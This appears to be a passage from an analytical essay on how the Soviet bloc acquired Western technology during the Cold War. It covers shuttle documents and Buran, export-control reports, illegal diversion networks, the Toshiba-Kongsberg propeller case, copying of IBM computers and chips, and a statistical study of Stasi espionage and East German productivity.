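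The same article attributes the resemblance between the two shuttles to espionage, while The Space Review concludes that the Soviets apparently got their shuttle information from commercial databases. Both may be describing the same documents. The white paper credited the KGB with papers on the shuttle's systems and heat shielding, and a NASA report that a KGB officer ordered from a public catalogue would appear in the records as a KGB acquisition. But public catalogues may not have supplied everything. The VPK was prepared to spend more than 50,000 rubles on documents about the orbiter's control system, which would be odd if anyone could buy them cheaply. Either some of those documents weren't public, or VPK officials didn't know that they were.

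### How much of Buran was a copy?

Buran flew once, on 15 November 1988, without a crew, and landed automatically after 205 minutes. From a distance it looked very much like an American orbiter, but buran.fr's *The orbiters and the launch vehicle* and the two Space Review articles describe many differences.

| | American shuttle | Buran |
|---|---|---|
| Planned load into orbit | 29 tons | 30 tons |
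| Planned load back to Earth | 14 tons | 20 tons |
| Main engines for launch | In the orbiter's tail | On the separate launch rocket |
| Onboard computer units | 5 | 4 |
| Computer memory | 106,496 words of 16 bits | 819,200 words of 32 bits |
| Front landing gear | Under the nose | Further back, where the cabin meets the cargo bay |

The position of the engines mattered most. Without heavy engines in its tail, Buran had quite different flying characteristics, so Soviet engineers couldn't simply reuse American figures for balance and control. *Soviet Buran Space Shuttle* also describes a change to the heat-resistant tiles. Both craft had tens of thousands of them, but Soviet engineers arranged theirs differently and thought their layout was better.

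Naboishchikov's *Main Aspects of BURAN Orbiter Aerodynamic Designing* describes how much work was left to do. Engineers at NPO Molniya, the bureau that designed the airframe, and their partner institutes made 85 wind-tunnel models and ran 36,630 experiments in 25 tunnels, nearly every suitable one in the country. The tunnels couldn't reproduce how air molecules break apart at the highest re-entry speeds, so specialists calculated the effect, which pushed the orbiter's nose up. The engineers then flew a one-eighth-scale model at up to sixteen times the speed of sound, and a full-size version with jet engines to practise landings. They revised their aerodynamic data three times, the last time only three months before launch.

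For most of the descent, Buran produced 3 to 6 percent more lift than its engineers had predicted, which was within their tolerances. The engineers couldn't have taken those predictions from NASA reports about a different vehicle.

Ushakov, in *Orbiter Configuration Development*, derives Buran's whole shape from its requirements. It had to carry cargo up to 17 metres long and 4.5 metres wide, and after leaving orbit it had to be able to reach an airfield 2,000 kilometres to the side of its path and land on a runway. Ushakov explains the wings, the tail and the cargo bay in the middle of the fuselage by these needs and never mentions the American shuttle. That omission is weak evidence of an independent design, since an engineer describing his own bureau's work would be unlikely to dwell on what it borrowed, and the payload requirements closely followed the American ones. Engineers asked for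 a vehicle that does what a rival's does will probably arrive at something similar even if they work out every curve themselves. buran.fr's *Systems's mains characteristics* attributes the design to both a long Soviet history of spaceplane concepts and a wish to match American capabilities by matching the American design.

The publications probably helped most at the beginning. They showed that serious engineers had examined a winged, tile-covered orbiter in detail and thought it would work, which could have spared Soviet designers from exploring some of the alternatives. The Soviets still needed their wind tunnels to learn how Buran itself would behave at ten times the speed of sound.

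Published information also misled Soviet analysts. The Space Review quotes Yuri Mozzhorin, who ran TsNIIMash, the leading Soviet institute for space research, on how the institute's analysts read the American announcements about the space shuttle. The United States was putting less than 150 tons a year into orbit, and now planned 60 launches a year that would carry 1,770 tons. The analysts correctly calculated that the shuttle would not make launches cheaper, and concluded that it must have a military purpose. They suspected that the Americans wanted to test laser and particle-beam weapons in orbit and bring them back to Earth for adjustment. The real explanation was that NASA's promises were far too optimistic.

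The decree therefore gave Buran the task of countering American military use of space. The programme took a large part of the Soviet space budget for a decade and ended in 1992 without a useful mission. The Space Review suggests that the theft of shuttle technology probably worked in America's favour, because the savings on development only left the Soviet Union with a spacecraft it couldn't afford to operate. By number of documents, the shuttle papers rank among the most successful acquisitions of the period, but their known military benefit was close to nothing. Soviet engineers may have used what they learned about materials and computing in other projects, but nobody has shown how much that was worth.

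### Satellites and French instruments

Satellites are a better place to look for a military benefit. The Director of Central Intelligence judged two Soviet systems so similar to American ones that the Soviets had either copied Western technology or at least benefited greatly from it. One was GLONASS, a navigation network like the American GPS that could guide ships and aircraft. The other relayed data between spacecraft and the ground. Information about GPS was already public, so open sources could well have helped with GLONASS. But the judgement relied on resemblance, which could have come from public reports, stolen drawings or Soviet engineers solving the same problem themselves.

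Scientific cooperation also gave the Soviet Union hardware. France and the Soviet Union had worked together in space for two decades on more than 75 projects, one of which supplied components of an imaging system called PIRAMIG that flew on the Salyut-7 space station. The Director of Central Intelligence considered such cooperation a significant source of technology, and thought Western scientists generally underestimated or ignored the intelligence role of their Soviet visitors. The Corson panel had limited its study to transfers from the United States. The French projects show that this limit left out something important, though they don't refute the panel's finding.

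### Engineering reports and scientific papers

Whether the 1984 estimate contradicts the panel depends mostly on what counts as open scientific communication.

A scientific paper typically reports a result and enough of the method for other specialists to judge it. A researcher who measures how a new alloy behaves at high temperature may publish the measurements and an explanation. An engineering report on a heat shield made from that alloy has to help whoever builds the shield. It might give dimensions, test results, the loads at which samples failed and the reasons for rejecting other designs. The panel had called this practical knowledge a "recipe", and feared that Soviet visitors would pick it up by working in American laboratories. NASA and its contractors were writing some of it down and putting it on sale. Soviet industry lacked this knowledge because its weakness was in engineering,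 not basic research.

On one reading, the panel's findings are consistent with the 1984 estimate, because the panel was asked about scientists and universities, while most of the documents in the estimate came from a government agency and the aerospace companies it paid. Controls on university physicists would not have kept a contractor's report on shuttle tiles out of the NTIS catalogue. The panel had also acknowledged that the Soviets got most of their scientific and technological information openly.

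The other reading is to take the panel's finding literally. It covered open scientific communication as well as universities, and the panel's list of seventeen channels included "open literature, including government publications". NASA employed researchers who published in the ordinary way, and some of the studies it funded probably came from universities. The panel also wrote that officials had shown it no documented case of a significant loss through open communication. By 1982 the Soviets had been collecting shuttle reports for more than ten years. If those reports count as scientific communication, either the agencies had not yet recognised the loss or they did not think it significant.

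The first reading fits the panel's evidence better, since its briefings and examples were mainly about exchanges, visits and university research. The 1984 estimate is largely consistent with the panel's claim about universities. But the phrase "open scientific communication" was too broad for what the panel had examined. The finding doesn't establish that open *publication* contributed very little, and for space technology that claim is probably wrong. How wrong is hard to say, because the declassified estimate doesn't separate papers by NASA's scientists from design studies by its contractors.

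The confusion persisted in 1987, when the National Academies returned to the subject. Their panel listed espionage, diversion and legal sales as the primary channels for the flow of Western technology and omitted open literature. The omission makes some sense in a study of export controls, which exempted data already in print, but a reader relying on that list would not have guessed that a secret estimate had ranked publications first in space technology.

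The distinction between reports and papers also matters for policy, because officials could restrict reports that the government had produced or paid for but could not classify a university's independent research. For unclassified material, the Director of Central Intelligence favoured warning the people who handled it, not a general halt to publication. He also favoured changing security and distribution procedures so that reports reached the Soviets late or unpredictably. Soviet designers chose the technology for a new system early and usually accepted only what was already proven, so a report that arrived after that choice might not be used until the next model. Delays would also hamper American companies and allied engineers, who ordered their reports from the same catalogue.

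## How much did trade and illegal diversion contribute?

When Soviet engineers could not learn from a report how to make something, they could sometimes learn it from a Western company willing to sell. The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) ranked the ways in which companies passed on this kind of knowledge. It is usually called the Bucy report, after J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments, who chaired the Pentagon task force that wrote it. The task force's members came from industry and government and included Gus Weiss, who read Vetrov's papers at the White House five years after the report.

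Separate subcommittees studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors. They rated seventeen ways of transferring technology and largely agreed on the order.

| Position | Ways of transferring technology |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | Turnkey factories; licences with extensive teaching; joint ventures; technical exchanges with continuing contact; training in high-technology fields |
| 6–12 | Processing equipment sold with know-how; engineering documents and technical data; consulting; licences with know-how; documented proposals; processing equipment without know-how; commercial visits |
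| 13–17 | Licences without know-how; products sold without operating and maintenance data; undocumented proposals; commercial literature; trade exhibits |

Factories and training ranked highest because the seller has to teach the buyer. The buyer asks questions, tries the answers and comes back with new problems, usually for several years, until the new plant works. A company that sells a finished product has no such relationship with the customer. The subcommittees also thought that engineers could rarely work out current manufacturing methods by taking a product apart. For example, they can see the pattern of a chip's circuits, but not the temperatures and timings used to make it.

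The Defense Science Board made two exceptions. It said that if an army could use a product as it was, officials should judge the product by what it could do and ignore the buyer's promises about how he would use it. The Board also wanted tight control of "keystone" equipment, meaning the one unusual machine that completes an otherwise ordinary production line.

The members admitted that their ranking was "obviously arbitrary". Several worked for companies that would have gained from fewer controls on product sales, although the same companies also sold the licences and training that the members wanted to restrict. The ranking also reflects how much know-how passes in a typical deal, not the total, and a country might make thousands of low-ranked purchases for every factory it buys.

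The ranking omits scientific papers because the task force looked only at what industrial firms did. But engineering documents ranked seventh, well above product sales, and the shuttle reports that NASA and its contractors published would belong in that group. Training and continuing contact ranked high, which also supports the Corson panel's view that long visits were riskier than published theory.

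### Legal purchases

Legal trade was the largest channel by value. American intelligence agencies estimated in 1984 that the Soviet Union had bought about $50 billion of Western machinery, equipment and other technology since 1970. Nobody knows how much of it helped the armed forces. The CIA believed that when the Soviet military wanted a dual-use technology, it almost always got it before civilian industry did.

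The CIA used the Kama truck plant as its example in the report that the Congressional Research Service reprinted. Over about seven years, the Soviet Union equipped the plant with more than $1.5 billion of American and West European machinery and technology, about 3 percent of the $50 billion. In 1981 Kama produced large numbers of trucks to military specifications, which Soviet forces used in Afghanistan and in units facing NATO in Eastern Europe.

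Kama fits the task force's argument, since Western firms had sold the means of making trucks year after year. But trucks were not an advanced military technology, and the Soviet Union already knew how to make them. The army probably got more and better trucks sooner than it otherwise would have, which matters in a war but is a different kind of gain from a stolen radar design.

Other legal purchases became diversions only after they arrived. The largest examples were two floating drydocks. The Soviet Union bought them from the West for civilian purposes, then gave one to its Pacific Fleet in 1978 and the other to its Northern Fleet in 1981. Each could hold several warships and was the only drydock in its fleet's area that could take the new Kiev-class aircraft carriers. No Soviet shipyard could have built one without major alterations to the yard. A navy learns almost nothing about building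 drydocks by buying one, so these purchases would come near the bottom of the Defense Science Board's ranking, but they solved a serious problem for the Soviet navy.

The Soviet Union also bought keystone equipment openly. In the 1970s it acquired American grinding machines for making the small, precise bearings used in missile guidance. The CIA thought a few of these machines could have supplied all the bearings that missile designers needed. It acknowledged that other countries sold similar but slower machines, and that Soviet machines could probably have done the job over a longer period if the factories had thrown away most of the bearings they made. The American machines therefore saved time, and probably a lot of metal, but they weren't essential.

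Some purchases were legal only because they were made before export controls applied. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Soviet Union bought hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon, the raw material for chips, before 1980, when the material was not controlled. After Western governments restricted the sales, Soviet buyers still obtained silicon through illegal diversion.

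### How a diversion worked

Soviet buyers left much of the illegal trade to Western businessmen, whom they paid either a fixed fee or a commission on the purchase price. The white paper describes a fairly standard sequence:

1. A Soviet trade official or intelligence officer found a trader who knew the market. They agreed on the goods, the price and the delivery date, often in Moscow, where Western investigators could not watch them.
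2. The trader bought the equipment through a company he controlled and gave a false account of the goods or the customer. The manufacturer usually thought it was making an ordinary sale.
3. The trader shipped the goods through other countries, sometimes reselling them on the way, so that it became hard to connect them with the original sale.
4. He delivered the equipment, and sometimes also installed and tested it. The Soviet side paid through a letter of credit at his bank.

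Richard Mueller, a West German, ran the best-documented network of this kind. He had supplied the Soviet bloc since the early 1970s, and by 1978 he was dealing almost exclusively with Soviet trade officials, some of whom were intelligence officers. At one point he had more than 75 firms in six countries. Between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chip-making equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars.

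Time magazine reported that in 1981 Mueller went on an official list of people forbidden to buy high technology. Over the next two years, a West German firm he controlled still bought two VAX minicomputers from the manufacturer's West German subsidiary.

Late in 1983, Mueller tried to deliver seven more VAX computers, which his front companies in South Africa and West Germany had bought in the United States. Swedish police and customs officers watched four crates in the port of Helsingborg, according to NZPA-AFP's *Computer probe*, and two American agents flew to South Africa to investigate. The Pentagon said the Soviets wanted the computers for designing chips, which is more plausible than the news agency's suggestion of a use in guiding nuclear missiles. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment, but the National Academies reported that some of it reached the Soviet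 Union.

This arrangement suited Soviet intelligence because the trader took nearly all the legal risk and needed little contact with Soviet officers. It also made the trade hard to measure. Much of the equipment passed through free zones, where customs officers were reluctant to open sealed shipments without strong evidence, and inspectors often lacked the technical skill to recognise a mislabelled machine. The National Academies' panel warned that the few cases investigators had uncovered might not be representative. In July 1986, three years after the VAX seizures, American investigators found another large shipment of computers, which had gone through Belgium to a Turkish buyer in Austria. By then some of the components had reached the Soviet Union.

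Legal trade could also lead to diversion. Soviet trade officers placed legal orders with small Western firms for several years, until the firms depended on the business, and then asked for something illegal.

### Chip-making equipment and the Western lead

By 1985 the Office of the Secretary of Defense had identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that took part in diversions, and it thought there were many more. Nearly half of the diversions that Western governments detected involved computers or chipmaking equipment. The diversion programme's central office in Moscow grew from about 12 people in 1970 to about 70 in 1983.

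The white paper counts more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chip-making equipment that the Soviets acquired between the early 1970s and the early 1980s. The buyers seem to have wanted working factories. In one year in the early 1970s, they illegally obtained 99 diffusion furnaces, which add impurities to silicon to give it the right electrical properties, and 30 machines for growing silicon crystals. The next year they diverted another 64 furnaces and 24 crystal-growing machines. The white paper lists 240 machines in all for those two years, about a tenth of the total.

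Western firms could have sold some of the 2,500 pieces of equipment openly, so not all of them should be counted as smuggled. The main text of the Pentagon's white paper attributes the equipment to dishonest traders and intelligence operations, but a caption describes it as both "controlled and uncontrolled". The white paper does not give the proportion that was uncontrolled.

The Pentagon claimed that this equipment was largely responsible for cutting the West's lead in microelectronics from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to 4 to 6 years in 1985. It did not explain how it had measured either lead. The 1987 National Academies panel, which had access to the intelligence, estimated that the Soviet Union was about 5 to 10 years behind in most dual-use technologies and did not appear to be closing the gap.

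These estimates overlap at 5 to 6 years, and the panel was giving an average for many technologies, so chips could have been an exception. They differ more on whether the gap was narrowing. The white paper describes a gap that had halved in a decade, while the panel saw little sign of narrowing and thought that relying on outdated Western designs might even have made the lag worse. The panel also judged that copying was generally unproductive for dense semiconductor devices, because the result depends more on how well a factory is run than on what is visible in the device. If that was right, a country could fall behind even if it owned thousands of Western machines.

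Even if the Western lead did shrink, that would not show that diversion was the cause. The Defense Science Board pointed out in 1976 that a country in second place tends to catch up without any special help. It makes its own improvements, as the leader must, and also benefits as older methods become widely known. Some of the six-year reduction that the Pentagon attributed mainly to acquired equipment would probably have happened anyway. The equipment almost certainly helped the Soviet Union make more chips, but the claim that it cut the Western lead in half is weak.

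### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The diversion with the clearest military purpose involved machines for shaping ship propellers. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how a Soviet trade organisation with KGB links approached a small Japanese trading company, which brought in Toshiba Machine, a firm half-owned by the electronics company Toshiba. In April 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to sell four computer-controlled milling machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed over 220 tonnes and could move its cutting tools along nine axes at once. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian firm, supplied the computer controls. In April 1983 Toshiba Machine sold four smaller five-axis machines for another $10.7 million.

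CoCom banned exports of machine tools with three or more independent axes. Toshiba Machine therefore told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler model to a civilian plant in Leningrad, and Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities a similar story. The machines went to Leningrad's Baltic shipyard, where two were in place by December 1983.

The deception lasted several years. According to The Christian Science Monitor, a former employee of the trading company wrote to the Japanese ministry, which investigated in 1986 but closed the case after Toshiba Machine's staff lied and destroyed documents. The ministry opened a second investigation after a newspaper published the story in March 1987. Norway and Japan both admitted the violations that year.

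A submarine's propeller makes noise as its blades pass through the uneven flow of water behind the hull. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (1987) explains that a computer-controlled machine can cut a complicated blade exactly to its mathematical design and avoid the small flaws that add to the noise. A navy can also fit better propellers to submarines it already has, whereas most other ways of making them quieter require a new design. The Soviets didn't need to copy the machines, because one or two could make enough propellers for a large part of the fleet. The Bucy task force was worried about this kind of keystone equipment.

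American officials said the effect of the Toshiba sale was enormous. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale* quotes John Lehman, then secretary of the navy, telling Congress that the Soviets had "closed the gap" in submarine quietness. A Pentagon source told the newspaper that a secret assessment put the Soviet gain at seven to ten years. But that estimate was for propellers, and a quiet submarine also needs quiet machinery.

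The Soviet navy was already building quieter submarines before the Toshiba machines arrived. *The Third Battle*, Cote's history of Cold War anti-submarine warfare, describes the American navy's surprise at how quiet the Victor III was. That submarine entered service in 1978, five years before the first Toshiba machines were in place. Its engineers had probably found ways to isolate the noisy machinery from the hull.

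Cote still considers the machines important. In the text that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, he quotes 1984 testimony that American ships could find the Victor III whenever they listened for low-frequency sound. He infers that its propeller was still making that sound. The Toshiba machines allowed the Soviets to make curved, swept-back blades that reduced it. By the mid-1980s they had combined such propellers with quiet machinery in the Akula, which could evade the American network of seabed listening devices. In his account, Soviet submarines were already getting quieter, and the machines helped remove one of the last sounds that the American navy could rely on.

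The Christian Science Monitor reported that some Toshiba employees, under questioning, said they had seen a French machine at the Baltic yard already cutting a "very twisted propeller" suitable for a quiet submarine. If they were right, the Soviets could have made such propellers without Toshiba, though perhaps fewer of them. But the employees were defending their own conduct, so their account needs independent confirmation.

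Estimates of the cost to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, according to King's College London. A congressman told a Japanese visitor that the navy would need 30 more submarines at $1 billion each to regain its advantage, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported. That calculation assumes the milling machines caused the entire loss. The larger figures also call for caution because of how the CIA's findings were used. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an account in *Studies in Intelligence* by a CIA analyst who worked on the case, says many people in the Defense Department used and leaked those findings to argue for much more spending on submarines and anti-submarine equipment.

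The same analyst described "strong but not conclusive" evidence that the parent company had transferred chip technology to Eastern Europe. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Computer Technology Sales Are Cited in New Charges* reports allegations that the company sold Czechoslovakia a complete chip factory in 1979, in a deal of doubtful legality, and illegally sold East Germany an assembly line in 1986. Japan denied that the company had done anything wrong. If the allegations were true, the sales might have mattered more in the long run than the milling machines, because a supplier that builds a whole factory usually has to teach its new owners to run it.

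The U.S. Naval Institute also suggested that the Soviets wanted propeller machines when they did because the Walker spy ring, a group of Americans who sold naval secrets to Moscow, had shown them how noisy their submarines were. The Soviets had understood the principles of quieting for years but may not have taken the problem seriously until then. If so, Soviet spies identified the problem and Western companies sold the means of fixing it, so anyone estimating the percentage due to espionage or diversion would have to divide the credit between them.

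### Why no table ranks all the channels

*Balancing the National Interest*, a 1987 report by a National Academies panel, named espionage, diversion and legal sales as the three primary channels through which the Soviet Union acquired Western technology. It did not include open publications among them. Espionage meant the covert collection of classified information, and diversion meant the illegal shipment of unclassified goods. Legal sales included purchases from countries outside CoCom, such as the European neutrals, India, Singapore and Brazil, which might sell their own technology or re-export someone else's.

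A journal article is neither classified nor an export-controlled product, and nobody has to sell it to the Soviet Union. The list does suggest that the 1987 panel's members, who had seen the intelligence, did not regard open science as a leading problem. This agrees with the Corson panel but adds little new evidence, because the 1987 panel did not estimate what the Soviets had learned from publications.

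The VPK's statistics cannot be used to rank the channels either, because they leave out most bulk diversion. In the late 1970s its collectors obtained about 700 embargoed dual-use products a year to copy. A diffusion furnace obtained this way could satisfy a requirement, but the 99 furnaces that went straight into factories in a single year would have added nothing to the VPK's total. The intelligence services' share of about 90 percent of the most significant acquisitions is therefore weak evidence of who equipped Soviet industry. The trade ministry met only about 15 percent of the VPK's requirements, but it would probably look much more important in a count that included bulk purchases.

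Dollar estimates are not a reliable way to compare illegal bulk purchases with the VPK's acquisitions. The Office of the Secretary of Defense thought the bulk purchases were probably worth far more, but it valued two decades of diverted hardware at only "perhaps billions of dollars". The VPK set aside the equivalent of $1.4 billion every year. If it spent just a third of that, the total would exceed $2 billion in five years. The Office's comparison can be right only if the diverted goods were worth many billions, or if the VPK spent much less than its budget suggests.

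The Los Angeles Times' *Project X* gives a higher estimate for the late 1980s, $1 billion to $2 billion a year for American technology on the black market. That range is close to the VPK's budget, and the article also repeats the white paper's claim about Soviet research projects, so the estimate may just be the VPK's budget figure, relabeled.

The best available figures for each channel are in different units:

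| Channel | What analysts counted | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| VPK collection, by all methods | Requirements fully met | Just over 3,500 in 1976–80 |
| Legal trade | Value of machinery and technology | About $50 billion in 1970–84 |
| Bulk purchases of chip-making equipment, partly legal | Major machines | More than 2,500 in about ten years |
| Uncontrolled documents from VPK collectors | Documents | 72,000–81,000 a year |

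These units can't be converted into one another. Ranking the channels would require knowing how much a drydock, a furnace and a radar manual each contributed to Soviet military power, and the National Academies' panel found that intelligence agencies could rarely establish this even for a single dual-use item.

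## Which acquisitions could Soviet-bloc industry use?

To benefit from a Western document or device, Soviet engineers had to turn it into something they could make and use themselves. The Corson panel called this absorption, the third of its four steps, and had little good evidence about it.

The VPK's records later provided a rough measure of how much was used. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Soviet military research projects used about half of the 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of Western hardware that collectors obtained each year, but only about a fifth of the documents. One likely reason is that hardware was usually expensive and obtained to fill a particular request, while many documents arrived in large batches. Both shares probably overstate how much the engineers absorbed. Every research institute and design bureau had to report monthly to a central office on what it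 had gained from foreign technology, so engineers had a reason to find some use for whatever arrived.

### Documents, devices and people

An engineer who wants to copy a foreign radar component can learn from a document how the circuit works, which alternatives failed and what test results to expect. With a sample, he can measure the component itself. But the document and the sample may both lack the know-how of the people who make the component.

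*Soviet Science and Weapons Acquisition* (Alexander 1982), a RAND study for the Corson panel, described what happened without this know-how. Typically a minister or political leader gave an institute a foreign device and ordered it to make a copy. The work was very difficult and took years, and the engineers said it set back their own research by almost as long. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev made this complaint about copying the American B-29 bomber as the Tu-4, and electronics engineers were still making it decades later. Alexander warned that the complaint might be self-serving, since others compared these engineers' work unfavourably with the American original.

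The Office of the Secretary of Defense argued that equipment had lasting value even for a buyer who got no know-how with it. Soviet engineers copied a complete set of Western machines for making printed circuit boards, to equip 11 production lines in the missile, armour and radar industries. They also obtained the American memory-chip tester that the electronics ministry had asked for, and copying its design saved several hundred man-years of work. These cases don't really contradict Alexander, because a machine contains some of its maker's know-how. A tester, for example, finds faults that a technician would otherwise have to learn to find. A factory that uses a foreign machine without copying it needs even less know-how, since its workers only have to learn to run it.

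Documents also helped Soviet engineers win arguments with their superiors. American intelligence agencies reported in 1984 that evidence that a Western system had worked helped overcome bureaucratic resistance to new ideas. Alexander gives an example from 1977, when an American magazine article on beam weapons named the Soviet physicist Leonid Rudakov. High officials noticed, and Rudakov told an American colleague that the attention had secured full funding for his fusion programme after considerable official doubt. If his account is right, an open publication changed a Soviet research budget without giving Soviet scientists any new information, an effect that no list of acquisitions would include.

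### How science reached weapons designers

Alexander explained that a new Soviet technology often had to pass through four organisations. It might start in an institute of the Academy of Sciences, then move to a ministry's research institute, a design bureau and finally a factory. Each had its own managers, rules and incentives. Russians often told him that dealings between ministries were harder than negotiations between hostile countries.

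Designers had good reasons to avoid new science. They couldn't rely on unfamiliar suppliers to deliver, and official handbooks limited their choice of materials and parts. Unlike most customers in the Soviet economy, the Ministry of Defence could also insist that a bureau deliver what it had promised. Designers therefore preferred components that already worked. American specialists who examined the Soviet SA-6 anti-aircraft missile found its engine "unbelievably simple but effective". Some of its parts were identical to those in other Soviet missiles that had entered service over more than ten years. There were exceptions, such as the T-64 tank of the late 1960s, in which almost every major system was new.

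Scientists mostly contributed before a weapon entered formal development. They tested whether an idea was feasible and improved new components until a cautious designer would accept them. Alexander reported that civilian scientists were doing several times as much of this work as in the 1960s. Counts by émigré scientists suggested that almost half of the Academy's institutes had taken part in military research. Scientists had a larger role in programmes for high-energy lasers and particle beams, which had no proven parts to reuse. Academy institutes made up about half of the 20 to 30 main participants in these programmes.

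Alexander's description of the designers supports the Corson panel's view that theory would do little for Soviet weapons in the near term. But he was worried because weapons were becoming more complex and the leading Soviet scientists were more likely to do military work than they had been twenty years earlier. He concluded that Soviet scientific contacts with the West had become more likely to help the Soviet military. He did not estimate how much more likely, and cautioned that little was known about how science becomes useful products in any country.

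### How long it took

In 1984, American intelligence agencies estimated that an important technology usually appeared in a Soviet weapon five to ten years after the Soviets acquired it. The main reason was that designers usually settled on their technology at the start of a project. The agencies also knew of recent cases that had taken only two or three years. They thought engineers could add less important technology to a project already under way if they had not yet built a prototype and did not have to redesign the whole system.

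Technology the Soviets acquired in 1978 would usually have entered service between 1983 and 1988. The Corson panel reported in 1982, so it could not have seen most of the military effects of what the Soviets had learned in the previous five years, whether from stolen documents or published ones.

According to the white paper, Western technology cut up to two years from advanced research projects and up to five from those at an earlier stage, but the basic time for fielding advanced weapons stayed about the same. Both could be true if designers used the time they saved to attempt more difficult weapons. The Soviet armed forces would then have gained better weapons, but not necessarily sooner.

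### Copying IBM's computers

The Soviet bloc's Ryad computers followed the architecture of IBM's 360 and 370 series. A computer's architecture is the set of instructions it can execute and the rules for storing and moving data. Computers with different circuits can share an architecture and run the same programs. Copying an architecture is easier than copying a chip, because engineers can use whatever components their own factories can make. Much of the information they need is also in the manuals that manufacturers give their customers' programmers.

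The greatest saving was in software. A country with IBM-compatible machines could use programs that Western companies had spent years writing. In 1984, American intelligence agencies thought software offered the Soviet Union its best chance of rapid progress in computing. They expected that Soviet programmers could adapt programs like those used for airline reservations or bank transactions for large military command systems.

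The East Germans were among the first to copy the IBM 360. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) cites the historian Kristie Macrakis, who found that East German experts had acquired and reverse-engineered more than a dozen computers by 1970. By 1973 the Dresden company Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year. Its engineers had clearly learned enough to build working machines, though not in large numbers.

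Copying also tied Soviet-bloc engineers to IBM's timetable. They could not start on a new model until IBM had designed it, and by the time their version was in production, IBM would probably have moved on to a newer one. In 1984 the American agencies estimated that the Soviet Union was three to ten years behind the United States in computing and expected the gap to grow. The agencies did not attribute the gap to an inability to design computers. Soviet engineers had produced original designs for small, medium and large machines, although the new Elbrus supercomputer seemed to be having trouble with reliability and production.

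### Why each new chip was harder to copy

To copy a chip, engineers open its package, photograph its layers under a microscope, trace the connections and reproduce the circuit. This worked well in the 1970s. The Office of the Secretary of Defense traced most Soviet integrated circuits to Western originals. One Soviet microprocessor was a modified version of the Intel 8080A, and its makers worked the American part number into its name, KR580IK80A. Soviet engineers also copied a family of Texas Instruments chips directly and used the copies in strategic and tactical weapons from the mid-1970s.

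These copies saved Soviet engineers from having to design the circuits and find their own mistakes, but they did not show factory workers how to make chips reliably. A factory makes many chips on one thin slice of silicon, and its yield is the share that work. According to American estimates from 1984, the main Soviet military producers often had yields of only 5 to 10 percent. Soviet factories had too little modern machinery and inadequate supplies of silicon and processing chemicals.

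A simplified example shows why this became a bigger problem as chips advanced. Suppose making a chip takes 100 steps and 99 percent of the chips survive each step. About 37 percent will work at the end. If a more advanced chip takes 300 steps with the same survival rate at each step, only about 5 percent will work. To return to 37 percent, the factory must cut losses at each step by about two-thirds, and it can't learn how to do that from the circuit it copied.

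Tracing the circuit was getting harder too. In a white paper, the Office of the Secretary of Defense predicted that copyists would have to follow hundreds of thousands of connections, work out how they fitted together and master more complicated processing. It expected them to need better Western equipment and more time for each chip, and the gap in microelectronics to widen. The office also credited Western equipment with having narrowed that gap, so it apparently expected a method that had worked for a decade to stop working.

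Low yields hurt the civilian economy more than the armed forces. The American agencies estimated that the West was two to ten years ahead in producing microelectronics, but they rated the Soviet Union roughly equal in military applications. An arms ministry with priority access to materials could throw away nineteen chips to get one for a missile, but a company that wasted as many could not sell computers cheaply.

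East Germany's attempt to make advanced memory chips shows that even a foreign company's willing help might not be enough. In 1985 Toshiba agreed to provide equipment and know-how for making 256-kilobit chips, in return for 25 million West German marks. East German factories still struggled to create the clean rooms that chip production needs, and shortages elsewhere in the planned economy delayed their work. Each chip cost more than 566 East German marks to make. The government sold them to domestic industry for 17 marks each, while similar chips in Western Europe cost the equivalent of 18 to 54.

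Stasi officers also collected material on the next generation of chips. In November 1986 the head of Carl Zeiss in Jena asked them for documents and samples of a one-megabit chip, which stores four times as much as its predecessor. In 1988 Stasi sources delivered a sample chip, manufacturing information and the production technology, according to Macrakis, as quoted by Glitz and Meyersson. The Stasi recorded the request as only partly fulfilled. The East Germans had received much of what they had asked for, but their factories could not yet make the previous chip at a reasonable cost.

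### A test from the Stasi's records

Stasi records also provide the best statistical evidence on whether stolen technology helped industry. They are relevant to the Soviet case because Soviet-bloc intelligence services shared so much. In 1980, just over half of the material that the KGB's Directorate T acquired came from allied services, especially East Germany's and Czechoslovakia's.

The Stasi's foreign intelligence branch destroyed most of its files in 1989 and 1990, but an electronic index survived. It lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that the branch received between 1968 and 1989, with the date, the source's code name and keywords describing the contents. Glitz and Meyersson used the 2,000 most common keywords to match the information to 16 industries. They matched 151,627 items, about two-thirds of which concerned computers, electronics and office machines.

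Glitz and Meyersson then compared each industry's productivity in East and West Germany. They measured total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. If espionage helped, the gap between the two countries should have narrowed more in industries that had recently received more information. To separate this effect from others, they accounted for patent applications in both countries and the size of the gap at the start.

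In their 2017 working paper, Glitz and Meyersson found that an increase of one standard deviation in the flow of information narrowed the gap by 6.9 percentage points, measured in logarithms. This result could have been misleading if the Stasi had targeted industries that were about to do well anyway. They therefore repeated the test using only information from sources already active at the start of the period, and again using the sudden loss of some informants. The effects were somewhat larger. They also checked whether Stasi information predicted changes in the gap between West Germany and other developed economies, which had no access to it, and found no effect.

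It is much less certain how much espionage helped the East German economy as a whole. The working paper estimated that West German industry was 189 percent more productive than East German industry in 1989, and would have been about 195 percent more productive without the spying. The version published in the *American Economic Review*, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson 2020), estimated that the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower without the spying. The working paper's figures imply that it would have been only about 2 percent lower. The published estimate deserves more weight, but the sixfold difference suggests that the result depends heavily on method.

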